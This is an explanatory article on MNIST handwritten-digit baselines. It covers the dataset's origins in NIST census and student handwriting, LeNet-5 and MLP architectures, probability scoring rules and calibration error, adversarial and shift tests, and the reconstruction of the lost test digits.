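# Baseline networks for MNIST handwritten digits in robustness and uncertainty research

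## The digits, the networks and the measures

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had assembled it by the summer of 1994 from scans by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the name is short for "modified NIST". Researchers have used it ever since to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case the ten digits. For MNIST, the classifier is usually a small neural network.

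A few of these networks have become reference baselines, the standard models against which researchers compare new methods. Each comes with a data split, a training recipe and a measure. Much of the comparison concerns robustness and uncertainty. To study robustness, researchers test whether a network still classifies a digit correctly after someone has rotated, blurred or tampered with it. Studies of uncertainty examine whether the probabilities a network assigns to its answers are reliable.

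On *The MNIST Database*, the web page that carried the files, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommended the digits to people who wanted to try learning methods on real data without much preparation. The digits are also easy to classify, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on defences against tampered images, warns that results on MNIST "do not always generalize to harder tasks". Researchers have to check for each method how far its results carry over.

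### The images

Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (white background) to 255 (black ink), and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and no one's handwriting appears in both sets. Researchers who need to tune settings hold back some training images as a validation set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, held back 10,000.

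The NIST originals are larger and purely black and white. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions, which turned pixels at the edges of strokes grey. They then placed the digit's centre of mass at the centre of the 28 by 28 field. These steps remove differences of size and position that a network would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

Yadav and Bottou (2019, *Cold Case*) reconstructed the original MNIST processing from surviving clues and found a rounding error that leaves the digits' average centre of mass half a pixel from the middle of the image. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test images. A person would not notice a half-pixel shift, so this result shows how closely a network can fit accidental details of its data.

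In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 (blank) or 1 (solid ink), and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contains a histogram with the same two peaks, and notes that rounding every pixel to pure black or white barely reduces a classifier's accuracy. Rounding therefore gives digits an unusual defence against tampering. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3, rounding undoes the change on all but about 6% of them. An ordinary convolutional network that rounded its inputs first had an error rate of at most 11.4% under one such attack, without any special training. Nobody involved in that test knew of an equally simple defence for photographs.

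### From pixels to ten probabilities

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the 784 pixels as one list. Each unit in its first hidden layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The units in the next layer do the same with the previous layer's outputs.

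Without the non-linear step, the network's layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, which classifies digits poorly. In LeCun and colleagues' table of results, a linear classifier misclassified 12.0% of the test images, while a network with one hidden layer of 800 units misclassified 1.6%.

Ovadia and colleagues used an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units, or 784-200-200-10 in shorthand. Its size is easy to count:

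- first hidden layer: 784 × 200 = 156,800 weights and 200 biases
- second hidden layer: 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights and 200 biases
- output layer: 200 × 10 = 2,000 weights and 10 biases

That makes 199,210 adjustable numbers, more than three for every training image.

An MLP's architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels were shuffled in the same way in every image, a newly trained MLP would do about as well. A convolutional network takes neighbouring pixels into account by sliding a small filter, for instance a 3 by 3 grid of nine weights, across the image and computing a weighted sum at each position. The result is a map of where a certain pattern occurs, such as the end of a stroke. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so the network does not have to learn the pattern again for each part of the image.

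The small convolutional network in the same study is called LeNet, a name used for several designs since 1989. It has 32 filters in its first layer and 64 in its second, followed by a fully connected hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs. Its first layer has 320 parameters (32 × 9 weights and 32 biases), compared with 157,000 in the first layer of the MLP.

Either network ends in ten raw scores, the logits, one per digit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit for digit k, then

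pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the ten terms add up to 1. With a logit of 2.2 for "3", 0 for "8" and very low values for the rest, the network gives 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "8". The digit with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. The softmax always divides the full probability among the ten digits, with no option for "not a digit", which is a problem when the image is a letter or a shoe.

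### Accuracy and two scores for probabilities

Accuracy is the share of test images on which the network's answer ŷₙ matches the true label yₙ:

accuracy = (1/N) Σₙ 1[ŷₙ = yₙ]

where N is the number of images and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On 10,000 images the measure is fairly coarse. Yadav and Bottou put the 95% margin on an error rate of 1% at about 0.2 percentage points, or 100 mistakes give or take 20. Accuracy also takes no account of confidence, since a correct answer at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.999.

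Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability that the network gave to the true digit:

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ log pₙ(yₙ)

For a single image this is the log loss, with the natural logarithm. It is also the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training.

The Brier score uses all ten probabilities. For one image,

Brier = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ)²

where K is 10 and tₖ is 1 for the true digit and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both scores.

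If a network assigns probability 0.9 to the true digit and 0.1 to one other, it is off by 0.1 on each. The squared errors add up to 0.02, so their average over the ten digits is 0.002. The log loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105. The table compares this prediction with a confident mistake and a pure guess. Its last column gives the predictive entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread across the digits.

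| Probabilities for one image | Brier score | Log loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the true digit, 0.1 on one other | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 on a wrong digit, 0.01 on the true one | 0.196 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 on every digit | 0.09 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The confident mistake scores about twice as badly as the guess on both measures, but the measures differ at extreme probabilities. If the mistaken network had given the true digit a probability of only 0.0001, its log loss (NLL) would have doubled to 9.2, while its Brier score would barely have changed, because that score cannot exceed 0.2. Ovadia and colleagues list as a drawback of NLL that it weights very small probabilities so heavily.

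The ceiling of 0.2 applies only when the Brier score is divided by the number of classes, and some published figures omit this division. Ovadia and colleagues include it in their definition, but their tables for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, contain values as high as 0.747, which must be undivided sums.

### Why honest probabilities should score best

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome really comes. The rule is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. When low scores are good, as here, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as

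S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

where Q is the true distribution, P is the forecast and S is the expected score. Strict propriety means that the two sides are equal only when P is Q.

Suppose a smudged image is a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 9 otherwise, and a network gives probability p to the 4. For a yes-or-no outcome y, the simple form of the Brier score is (p − y)², and its expected value is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

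The slope of this expression is 2(p − 0.7), so the minimum lies at the honest answer, p = 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.21 there and 0.30 at p = 1. If the penalty were the plain distance |p − y| instead of its square, it would average 0.42 at p = 0.7 and still 0.30 at p = 1, so anyone who trained or selected networks by that rule would end up with overconfident ones.

The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that ordinary softmax training therefore rewards correct probabilities, at least in principle. Accuracy corresponds to the zero–one loss, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes as a standard example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. In the smudged example, probabilities of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all give the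 same accuracy, so accuracy cannot distinguish a network that gives the correct probability from an overconfident one.

In practice, test error and NLL can move in opposite directions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by NLL on the same images.

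Strictly proper scoring rules all rank a perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they may rank imperfect ones differently however much data there is. For example, two networks might classify the same 100 digits. Network A gives 0.99 to the true digit on 99 of them and 0.000001 on the last, with the remainder on one wrong digit each time. Network B gives 0.88 to the true digit every time and 0.12 to one other. A has the better Brier score (0.0020 against 0.0029), but B has the better NLL (0.128 against 0.148). Which is preferable depends on how harmful a rare mistake made with near certainty would be.

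### Calibration and entropy

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the plain version: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure this on a finite test set, they sort the predictions into M bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

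ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m. Suppose a network is 0.99 confident on 9,000 test digits and right on 99.5% of those, and 0.7 confident on the other 1,000 and right on 60%. The gaps are 0.005 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0145. That looks small, although the network overstates its case by ten points on exactly the digits where it is in doubt. With a test set as easy as MNIST, this is a real risk.

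ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues observe that a model can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. On digits, such a network would give each class a probability of about 0.1 and be right about a tenth of the time, which makes it calibrated but useless. The Brier score does penalize this network. It splits into uncertainty − resolution + reliability, where reliability measures miscalibration and resolution measures how far the predictions move away from the overall frequencies. Because the constant network has no miscalibration and no resolution, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, about 0.09.

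Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that ECE can even be lower for the less honest of two forecasters. They take n yes-or-no cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who states each probability correctly spreads the cases over all m bins, and chance alone produces an error of order √(m/n). A forecaster who always answers one half puts every case in a single bin and gets an error of order 1/√n. With 10,000 cases and 100 bins, the errors are roughly 0.1 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second. The number of bins can also reverse a ranking of real networks. When Lu and colleagues compared versions of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, the trend reversed between 5 bins and 2,000, so an ECE is hard to interpret without its bin count.

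Predictive entropy needs no label at all:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one digit and log 10, about 2.3, when it is spread equally over the ten digits. It measures how uncertain a network's prediction is, not whether the prediction is correct. In the table above, the confident but wrong prediction has the lowest entropy of the three.

### Four kinds of test

In an i.i.d. test, the images come independently from the same distribution as the training images. The 10,000 MNIST test digits are used for this test, and a baseline's headline accuracy is nearly always its accuracy on them.

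A shifted input is a digit that has been altered but keeps its label. Ovadia and colleagues rotated the test digits and slid them sideways by increasing amounts. Because the labels are still correct, every measure above still applies. Accuracy normally falls as the shift grows, and ideally confidence falls with it, so that a user can tell when to stop relying on the network.

An out-of-distribution input belongs to none of the ten classes, for instance a letter of the alphabet. Some papers also use the term for shifted digits. An input outside the ten classes has no correct label, so accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE cannot be computed, and researchers look at confidence and entropy instead. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that a network's predictions should be highly uncertain on data so far from its training set.

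A worst-case test measures a network's accuracy on images altered to do that particular network the most damage, usually with no pixel changing by more than ε. It differs from shift because the changes are found by search, and a random change of the same size may do no harm. The test also assumes that a change within the limit leaves the true label the same, which is not guaranteed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* describes a model that rounds its inputs and so withstands changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Rounding also makes certain pairs of images identical, so the model cannot tell them apart even though people read them as different digits.

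Success on one test is weak evidence of success on others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presented a digit network that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried in the paper. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, then attacked the network under other limits, such as a cap on how many pixels may change, and found it highly vulnerable. It also classified unrecognisable images with high certainty. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that the same network's error stayed below 5% when the digits were rotated by 20 degrees, but its accuracy fell to 65% when a worst-case attack followed the rotation.

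## LeNet-5 and its successors: how the baseline became fixed

Yadav and Bottou point out that the first paper to mention MNIST, in 1994, compared classifiers. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were developing systems to read handwritten digits, and they tested many learning methods on the same images. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, reported training time, recognition time and memory use alongside accuracy. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), expanded the comparison and described LeNet-5, a convolutional network that NCR was already using in its cheque readers. Many later MNIST baselines take their name, layout or error rate from this paper.

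### The layers of LeNet-5

The network takes a 32 by 32 pixel image, which is the usual 28 by 28 field with a blank border. The border lets the end of a stroke near a digit's edge fall in the middle of the area that the later filters cover. Seven layers follow the input. In their names, C stands for convolutional, S for subsampling and F for fully connected.

| Layer | Operation | Output | Adjustable parameters |
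|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6 filters of 5 × 5 | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 6 × 26 = 156 |
| S2 | shrinks each map by half | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| C3 | 16 filters of 5 × 5, each reading 3, 4 or 6 maps | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | shrinks each map by half | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
| C5 | 120 filters, each reading all 16 maps | 120 values | 120 × 401 = 48,120 |
| F6 | weighted sums | 84 values | 84 × 121 = 10,164 |
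| Output | distances to ten fixed patterns | 10 values | none |

The parameters add up to exactly 60,000. Because the filters share their weights across positions, these parameters serve about 345,000 connections.

A subsampling layer adds up the four values in each 2 by 2 block, multiplies the sum by a learned coefficient, adds a bias and applies an S-shaped function. This deliberately lowers the resolution, because a network that relied on the exact positions of features would do badly on new handwriting. A 7, for example, has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a downstroke near the bottom, but their exact positions vary from writer to writer.

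In C3, six filters read three of the S2 maps, nine read four, and one reads all six. This gives 6 × 76 + 9 × 101 + 151 = 1,516 parameters. LeCun and colleagues left out the other connections to limit the size of the network and to make the filters learn different features from different inputs.

The output layer differs most from current practice. Each digit has a fixed pattern of 84 values, all +1 or −1, which the designers drew by hand as a picture of the character on a grid of 7 by 12. The network computes the squared distance between the F6 values x and the pattern w for each digit k:

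dₖ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − wₖⱼ)²

The digit with the smallest distance is the answer. One reason for this design was that a recognizer in a cheque reader also receives stray marks and badly cut characters, which it should reject. A distance can be large for all ten digits at once. The paper also describes a training criterion with an extra class for "rubbish", which amounts to the probabilities

pₖ = exp(−dₖ) / (exp(−j) + Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ))

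where j is a positive constant. If an image lies far from every pattern, all the exp(−dᵢ) terms are tiny and nearly all the probability goes to the rubbish class. The ordinary softmax has no such term, and the networks that later took over the name LeNet use the ordinary softmax.

### The 1998 error rates

LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 for 20 passes through the 60,000 training images, lowering the learning rate in steps from 0.0005 to 0.00001. This took two to three days on one processor of a Silicon Graphics server. The test error settled at 0.95% after about ten passes, while the training error fell to 0.35%. They then added 540,000 randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and slanted copies of the training digits. They kept the number of training steps the same, so the network saw each image only about twice, and the test error fell to 0.8%. Of the 82 digits it still got wrong, some were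 ambiguous, but people could easily read several of the others.

The paper compared LeNet-5 with a range of other methods on the same test digits. One of the strongest was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible margin.

| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, comparing raw pixels | 5.0% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 300 or 1,000 units | 4.7% or 4.5% |
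| MLP, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1, about 2,600 parameters | 1.7% |
| SVM | 1.4% |
| LeNet-4, about 17,000 parameters | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained with distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Boosted LeNet-4, trained with distorted copies | 0.7% |

LeNet-1 made far fewer mistakes than an MLP with 300 hidden units, which has about 90 times as many parameters, so the network's structure evidently mattered more than its size. The best system added up the outputs of three copies of LeNet-4. The first copy was trained in the usual way, the second on digits half of which the first had misclassified, and the third on digits that the first two classified differently.

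The paper gives an uncertainty of about 0.1 percentage points for these error rates, which is one standard error for a 1% error rate on 10,000 images. The order of the last three rows is therefore less certain than the gap between the convolutional networks and the MLPs.

LeCun and colleagues also measured how many test digits each system had to reject to bring its error down to 0.5%. A system rejected a digit when the scores of its top two classes were too close together, so this was an early test of whether a network is less confident about the images it misclassifies. Two modified versions of LeNet-4 had the same 1.1% error as the original but needed to reject fewer digits. They wrote that rejection performance matters more than raw error in many applications.

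### The results page and the falling record

The web page on which LeCun and colleagues published the digits eventually listed nearly 70 results, from the 1998 figures to those of a 2012 paper. Each entry gives the classifier, any preprocessing, the test error and a reference. Since everyone had the same training and test files, researchers could compare a new method with dozens of others without rerunning them. Only one entry carries a margin of error, and the table has no column for rejection rates, training time or memory, so researchers compared methods on test error alone.

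Some of the numbers changed in copying. The page lists a 2.95% error for an MLP with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units, but the 1998 paper reports that result for layers of 1,000 and 150. A table in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) credits the 1998 paper with a 1.6% error for an MLP trained on distorted digits. The 1998 paper reports 3.6% and 3.8% for such MLPs with a single hidden layer, and 1.6% for a network tested on deslanted digits.

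Simard and colleagues made the largest advance of those years with a new way of making extra training images. They drew a random displacement for every pixel, smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together, and resampled the image. The result looks like the same digit written in a shakier hand. These elastic distortions cut the error of an MLP with 800 hidden units from 1.6% to 0.7%, and a simple convolutional network trained with them reached 0.4%. The team held back 10,000 training images to choose their settings.

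Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland then used graphics processors to train much larger networks on distorted digits. An MLP with five hidden layers and about 12 million parameters reached 0.35% error, which matched or beat every convolutional network at the time. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) notes that such networks overfitted without the distortions. The group next turned to committees. According to the results page, a committee of 25 MLPs, each with 800 hidden units, reached 0.39%, while committees of seven and 35 convolutional networks reached 0.27% and 0.23%. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained committee members on differently preprocessed digits and averaged their predictions. They claimed the first near-human performance on MNIST. Deep ensembles, a standard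 method in uncertainty research, also average the predictions of several networks.

Later committees have claimed error rates down to about 0.1%, or ten mistakes in 10,000. At that level, a few unusual digits can decide which system holds the record. In *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, Keysers (2007) had already compared the individual mistakes of four leading systems, with error rates from 0.42% to 0.63%. He resampled the test set many times and found no significant difference among three of them. The fourth, the convolutional network of Simard and colleagues, was significantly better than two of the others. All four systems misclassified the same digit in only eight cases. Some of the hard digits were ambiguous, such as a 4 that could equally be a 9.

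Keysers gives an estimate of 0.2% for human error, though nobody had measured it on the whole test set. He also warns that MNIST has no separate development set, so some groups may have tuned their systems on the test digits. Checking whether the low error rates are real requires unused digits, and Yadav and Bottou later recovered 50,000 of them.

### Why papers kept the plain networks

Researchers who study robustness and uncertainty mostly use an MLP or a small convolutional network with an error rate of 1% to 2%, rather than the networks with the lowest recorded error on MNIST. Their reasons have little to do with accuracy.

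One reason to use a small network is that it takes less computing time. Comparing ten methods under several random seeds requires dozens of training runs, or thousands if each method uses a committee of 35 networks. A small network that took days to train in 1998 takes minutes on current hardware. Its code is also short enough for others to check and rerun. Simard and colleagues argued for this kind of simplicity in 2003. They left out momentum, weight decay and other refinements "for maximum reproducibility", after finding on held-out digits that these did not help.

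The record systems would also make awkward baselines for robustness. Their training sets contain artificially shifted, slanted or warped digits, so a test on shifted digits would partly measure how closely the training distortions resemble the test. It is also hard to tell whether a network is less confident when it is wrong if it makes only 23 mistakes on the test set, compared with 150 at an error rate of 1.5%.

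An MLP also serves as a fixed baseline for methods that don't use the arrangement of the pixels. As the previous section explained, shuffling the pixels the same way in every image makes no difference to an MLP trained from scratch on the shuffled images. LeCun and colleagues noted in 1998 that the same is true of an SVM, and thought this made its accuracy more remarkable. Researchers later began to treat "permutation-invariant MNIST", in which a method may not use knowledge of which pixels are neighbours, as a separate version of the task.

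The restriction rules out convolutional filters. It also excludes distorted training copies and slant removal, because both move ink to adjacent pixels. In Simard and colleagues' table, the 1.6% for an MLP without distortions qualifies, but the 0.7% for the same network with elastic distortions does not. The results page lists a few more that qualify, including 1.4% for an SVM and 1.53% for an MLP with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, which Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2005.

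Permutation-invariant MNIST is useful for testing general learning methods. If a new way of training an MLP reduces the error from 1.6% to 1.2%, the improvement cannot come from a better model of handwriting, since the method has no information about how the pixels are arranged. The name can mislead, because a trained MLP fails completely if someone shuffles the pixels of only the test images.

### One name, several networks

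People have used the name LeNet even more loosely since 1998, partly because of example code. Keras and PyTorch, two widely used neural network libraries, each provide a short script that trains a convolutional network on MNIST, and many people start from one of these. Neither network is LeNet-5, and the table compares them with the 1998 design and the convolutional network of Simard and colleagues, using parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

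| Network | Convolutional filters | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 6 and 16, of 5 × 5 | 120 and 84 | 60,000 |
| Simard and colleagues (2003) | 5 and 50, of 5 × 5 | 100 | 132,540 |
| PyTorch example, older Keras example | 32 and 64, of 3 × 3 | 128 | 1,199,882 |
| Newer Keras example | 32 and 64, of 3 × 3 | none | 34,826 |

The two Keras scripts use the same filters, but the older script's network has 34 times as many parameters. It shrinks the maps only once, which leaves 64 maps of 12 by 12, or 9,216 values. Connecting these to 128 hidden units takes 1,179,776 parameters, 98% of the network's total. The newer script shrinks the maps twice and connects them directly to the ten outputs.

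The LeNet in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of uncertainty methods has the same dimensions as the PyTorch example. If it also shrinks the feature maps only once, after the second convolution, it has 20 times as many parameters as LeNet-5.

The library networks also replace the S-shaped function with the ReLU and keep the largest value in each 2 by 2 block instead of a scaled sum. Each filter in the second layer now takes all the maps from the first as input. At the output, a softmax replaces the distances to fixed patterns. Most of the library networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting.

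These differences hardly affect accuracy on clean digits, since almost any such network gets about 99% right, but they may matter a good deal for uncertainty. The 1998 output layer was meant to help reject images that are not characters, and the softmax has no such mechanism. Two papers that report the confidence of "LeNet" on letters or shoes may therefore be describing networks that behave quite differently, so a reader has to check the layers before comparing the results.

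### Baselines as tested code

One remedy is to define a baseline by its code instead of its name. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) introduced a library of 83 such baselines, covering 19 methods over 9 tasks, with at least five measures for each task. Several contributors, including Zachary Nado, had worked on the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues.

Each baseline is a complete program that loads the data, trains the network and evaluates it. The default settings are those that performed best, so a user who runs the program unchanged should reproduce the published result. Nado and colleagues report all results over several seeds and include automatic tests of the code. They also describe how to tune a baseline. For one task, detecting eye disease in diabetic patients, they tried 50 combinations of settings over a wide range and another 50 close to the best of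 these. They selected the combination that performed best on the validation images, then retrained the network with it on the training and validation sets together.

The library's table of supported methods lists 12 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 11 for the CIFAR sets. For MNIST it lists only variational inference, which learns a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. MNIST therefore lacks the tested, tuned set of competing methods that the library offers for photographs, and authors who use MNIST still largely build their own baselines.

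Authors usually put more effort into their own method than into the baseline, and a poorly tuned baseline makes the new method look better. Nado and colleagues cite four retrospective studies, which cover language models, image generators, image classifiers and methods for training on large batches, but not handwritten digits. They say that such studies often find that a simpler baseline works best after correcting for flawed experiments or insufficient tuning.

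In 1998, an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, trained without distorted copies of the images, had an error rate of 4.5% on MNIST. In 2003, Simard and colleagues got 1.6% from one with 800 units, also without distorted copies. They suggested that faster computers might have helped by allowing hundreds of passes through the data, whereas the 1998 networks had needed only 10 to 20. They also suggested cross-entropy as a possible reason, since it trained faster than the squared error used earlier. A new method with an error rate of 3% would have beaten the 1998 baseline but done worse than the 2003 one, although the two networks have almost the same design. The gap of nearly three points between them is larger than most improvements that papers on MNIST have claimed since.

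### The baseline as a judge

Some recent work uses a digit classifier to evaluate another model. Wang (2026), in *ELVAE*, studies a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. His version encodes each digit as eight numbers and estimates the uncertainty of each number. To test whether these estimates are meaningful, he adds random noise to each number in proportion to its estimated uncertainty and checks whether a classifier still assigns the reconstructed image to the same digit.

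Wang uses a classifier to read the digits, because checking 10,000 of them several times by eye would be impractical. He trains an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units on real digits, freezes its weights, and counts how often its prediction changes when he adds the noise. Averaged over three training runs of the autoencoder, the prediction changed 1.98 times as often for digits with high estimated uncertainty as for those with low. Part of that gap arose because the uncertain digits received more noise. When the amounts of noise were matched, the ratio fell to 1.33.

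The result depends on how well the MLP classifies digits. Its accuracy on real test images is 94.79%, and its error rate of 5.2% is higher than that of any MLP in the 1998 table. Some of these errors do not affect the result, because Wang compares two predictions from the same classifier, and a digit misclassified the same way both times does not count as a change. But a weak classifier may also change its prediction when a person would see the same digit in both images. Repeating the autoencoder's training does not expose this problem, since all three runs use the same frozen MLP. The accuracy on real digits also does not show how well the MLP classifies reconstructed digits, which it was not trained on.

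Wang addresses part of this concern by repeating one of his comparisons using a separately trained convolutional network, which classifies 98.84% of the test digits correctly. He uses it only to check which group of digits changes more often, not to compare the sizes of the effects. Even this more accurate network makes 116 mistakes on the test set, compared with 95 for LeNet-5 in 1998.

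## The recovered test digits: what the MNIST test set measures

Nearly all error rates quoted for MNIST, including the 116 and 95 mistakes being compared, were measured on the same 10,000 test digits. Researchers have reused these digits for three decades, so some networks may have low error partly because of choices that happened to suit those particular images. A few of the digits are also mislabeled. Knowing who wrote the digits and how they ended up in the test set helps in judging how much either problem matters.

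### Census workers and high-school students

In 1992 the US Census Bureau and NIST tested how well machines could read handwritten characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports the results. Each participant received a disc of labelled characters for training, Special Database 3 (SD-3), and later a second disc without labels, which NIST called Test Data 1 and which is also known as Special Database 7 (SD-7). Twenty-six organisations sent back answers from more than 45 systems.

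The error rates on the SD-7 digits ran from 1.6% to 20.7%, and about half the systems were below 5%. One person also classified the first 10,000 digits, at about two per second, and got 1.57% wrong. LeCun and colleagues recall that many competitors had error rates under 1% on digits held back from the training data and were distressed by their much worse results on SD-7. Only 11 of the 47 systems in NIST's table had error rates above 10%, although some accounts put the new error rate at about that level.

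The table does not isolate the effect of switching discs, because participants could train on their own data. Patrick Grother of NIST measured this effect more directly in a chapter of the same report. He took the digits of 500 writers from each disc and used a single classifier, which compares a new digit with stored examples. He trained it on 450 writers at a time and tested it on other writers from the same disc or on writers from the other disc.

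| Training digits | Error on SD-3 | Error on SD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| SD-3 | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| SD-7 | 3.5% | 3.8% |

After training on SD-3, the classifier had an error rate of 1.7% on SD-3 and 6.8% on SD-7. About 2.1 points of that difference arise because the SD-7 digits are harder even for a classifier trained on them, which got 3.8% wrong. The other 3.0 points come from training on SD-3 instead of SD-7. Grother concluded that SD-7 covers the variety in SD-3 but not the other way round. That seems slightly too strong, since training on SD-7 instead of SD-3 doubled the error on SD-3.

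The two discs differ in several ways. Census field workers wrote the SD-3 digits. Only 2,100 of the 3,400 who received the form returned it, and they were presumably the more motivated ones. The SD-7 digits came from 500 high-school students, who filled in the form as a short class exercise. The students crossed their sevens far more often than the field workers did. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its SD-3 training data and changed nothing else, its error on SD-7 fell from 4.7% to 4.1%.

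The discs also differed in their segmenter, the program that cuts individual characters out of the scanned forms. The one NIST used for SD-3 failed on a much larger share of characters. If it failed mostly on the messy ones, SD-3 lost its hardest digits. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) lists both the segmentation and the change of writers. So the shift between the discs came partly from handwriting and partly from segmentation, and nobody has separated the two effects.

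### How MNIST mixed the two groups

LeCun and colleagues, who made MNIST, regarded this shift as a defect in a benchmark. They accepted that such a mismatch can happen in practice, but thought it prudent and usually possible to guard against it. They also objected because their methods adjusted a classifier's complexity to suit the training data, which works poorly if the test data follow a different distribution.

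They therefore divided the students into two groups of 250 and put one group's digits in the training set and the other's in the test set. They then brought each set up to 60,000 with census digits, taken from different parts of SD-3 so that no writer appeared in both. They released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits, and the other 50,000 were lost.

The training and test sets now both contain digits written by students and census workers in roughly equal numbers. The test therefore no longer measures how well a network classifies digits from a new group of writers, which the 1992 competitors had failed to do.

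The order of the digits in the files reflects their two sources. Yadav and Bottou traced the test images and found that students wrote the first 5,001 and 48 census workers wrote the remaining 4,999. Testing on only the first 1,000 digits therefore uses students' digits alone. LeCun and colleagues give the opposite order on the MNIST web page, where they state that the first 5,000 test digits come from the census workers and are easier. For most of the training file, student and census digits alternate, and the census digits keep their original order. Half of any batch of consecutive images is thus likely to come from a single writer, and Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the images before training.

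### Recovering the missing 50,000

To find the lost test digits, Yadav and Bottou had to repeat the processing that turned NIST's scans into MNIST images. The surviving two-paragraph description is fairly precise about which digits to select but gives few details of how the makers cropped, shrank and centred them. Bottou had worked with the original group, and he and Yadav knew of unusual resizing code in an old software package called Lush.

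Their first reconstruction gave normal results in experiments, but they could not reliably pair its images with the real ones because many digits look alike. They made progress by starting with a few that were easy to match. For example, the faintest zero in their training set was clearly the faintest zero in MNIST, so they adjusted the resizing until the grey pixels at its edges matched. Once the images were close enough, they ran an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance between paired images. They inspected the worst pairs, corrected the processing and ran the algorithm again.

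The worst pairs also explain why the published recipe yields one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero is a duplicate in NIST's data that the makers of MNIST had noticed and removed.

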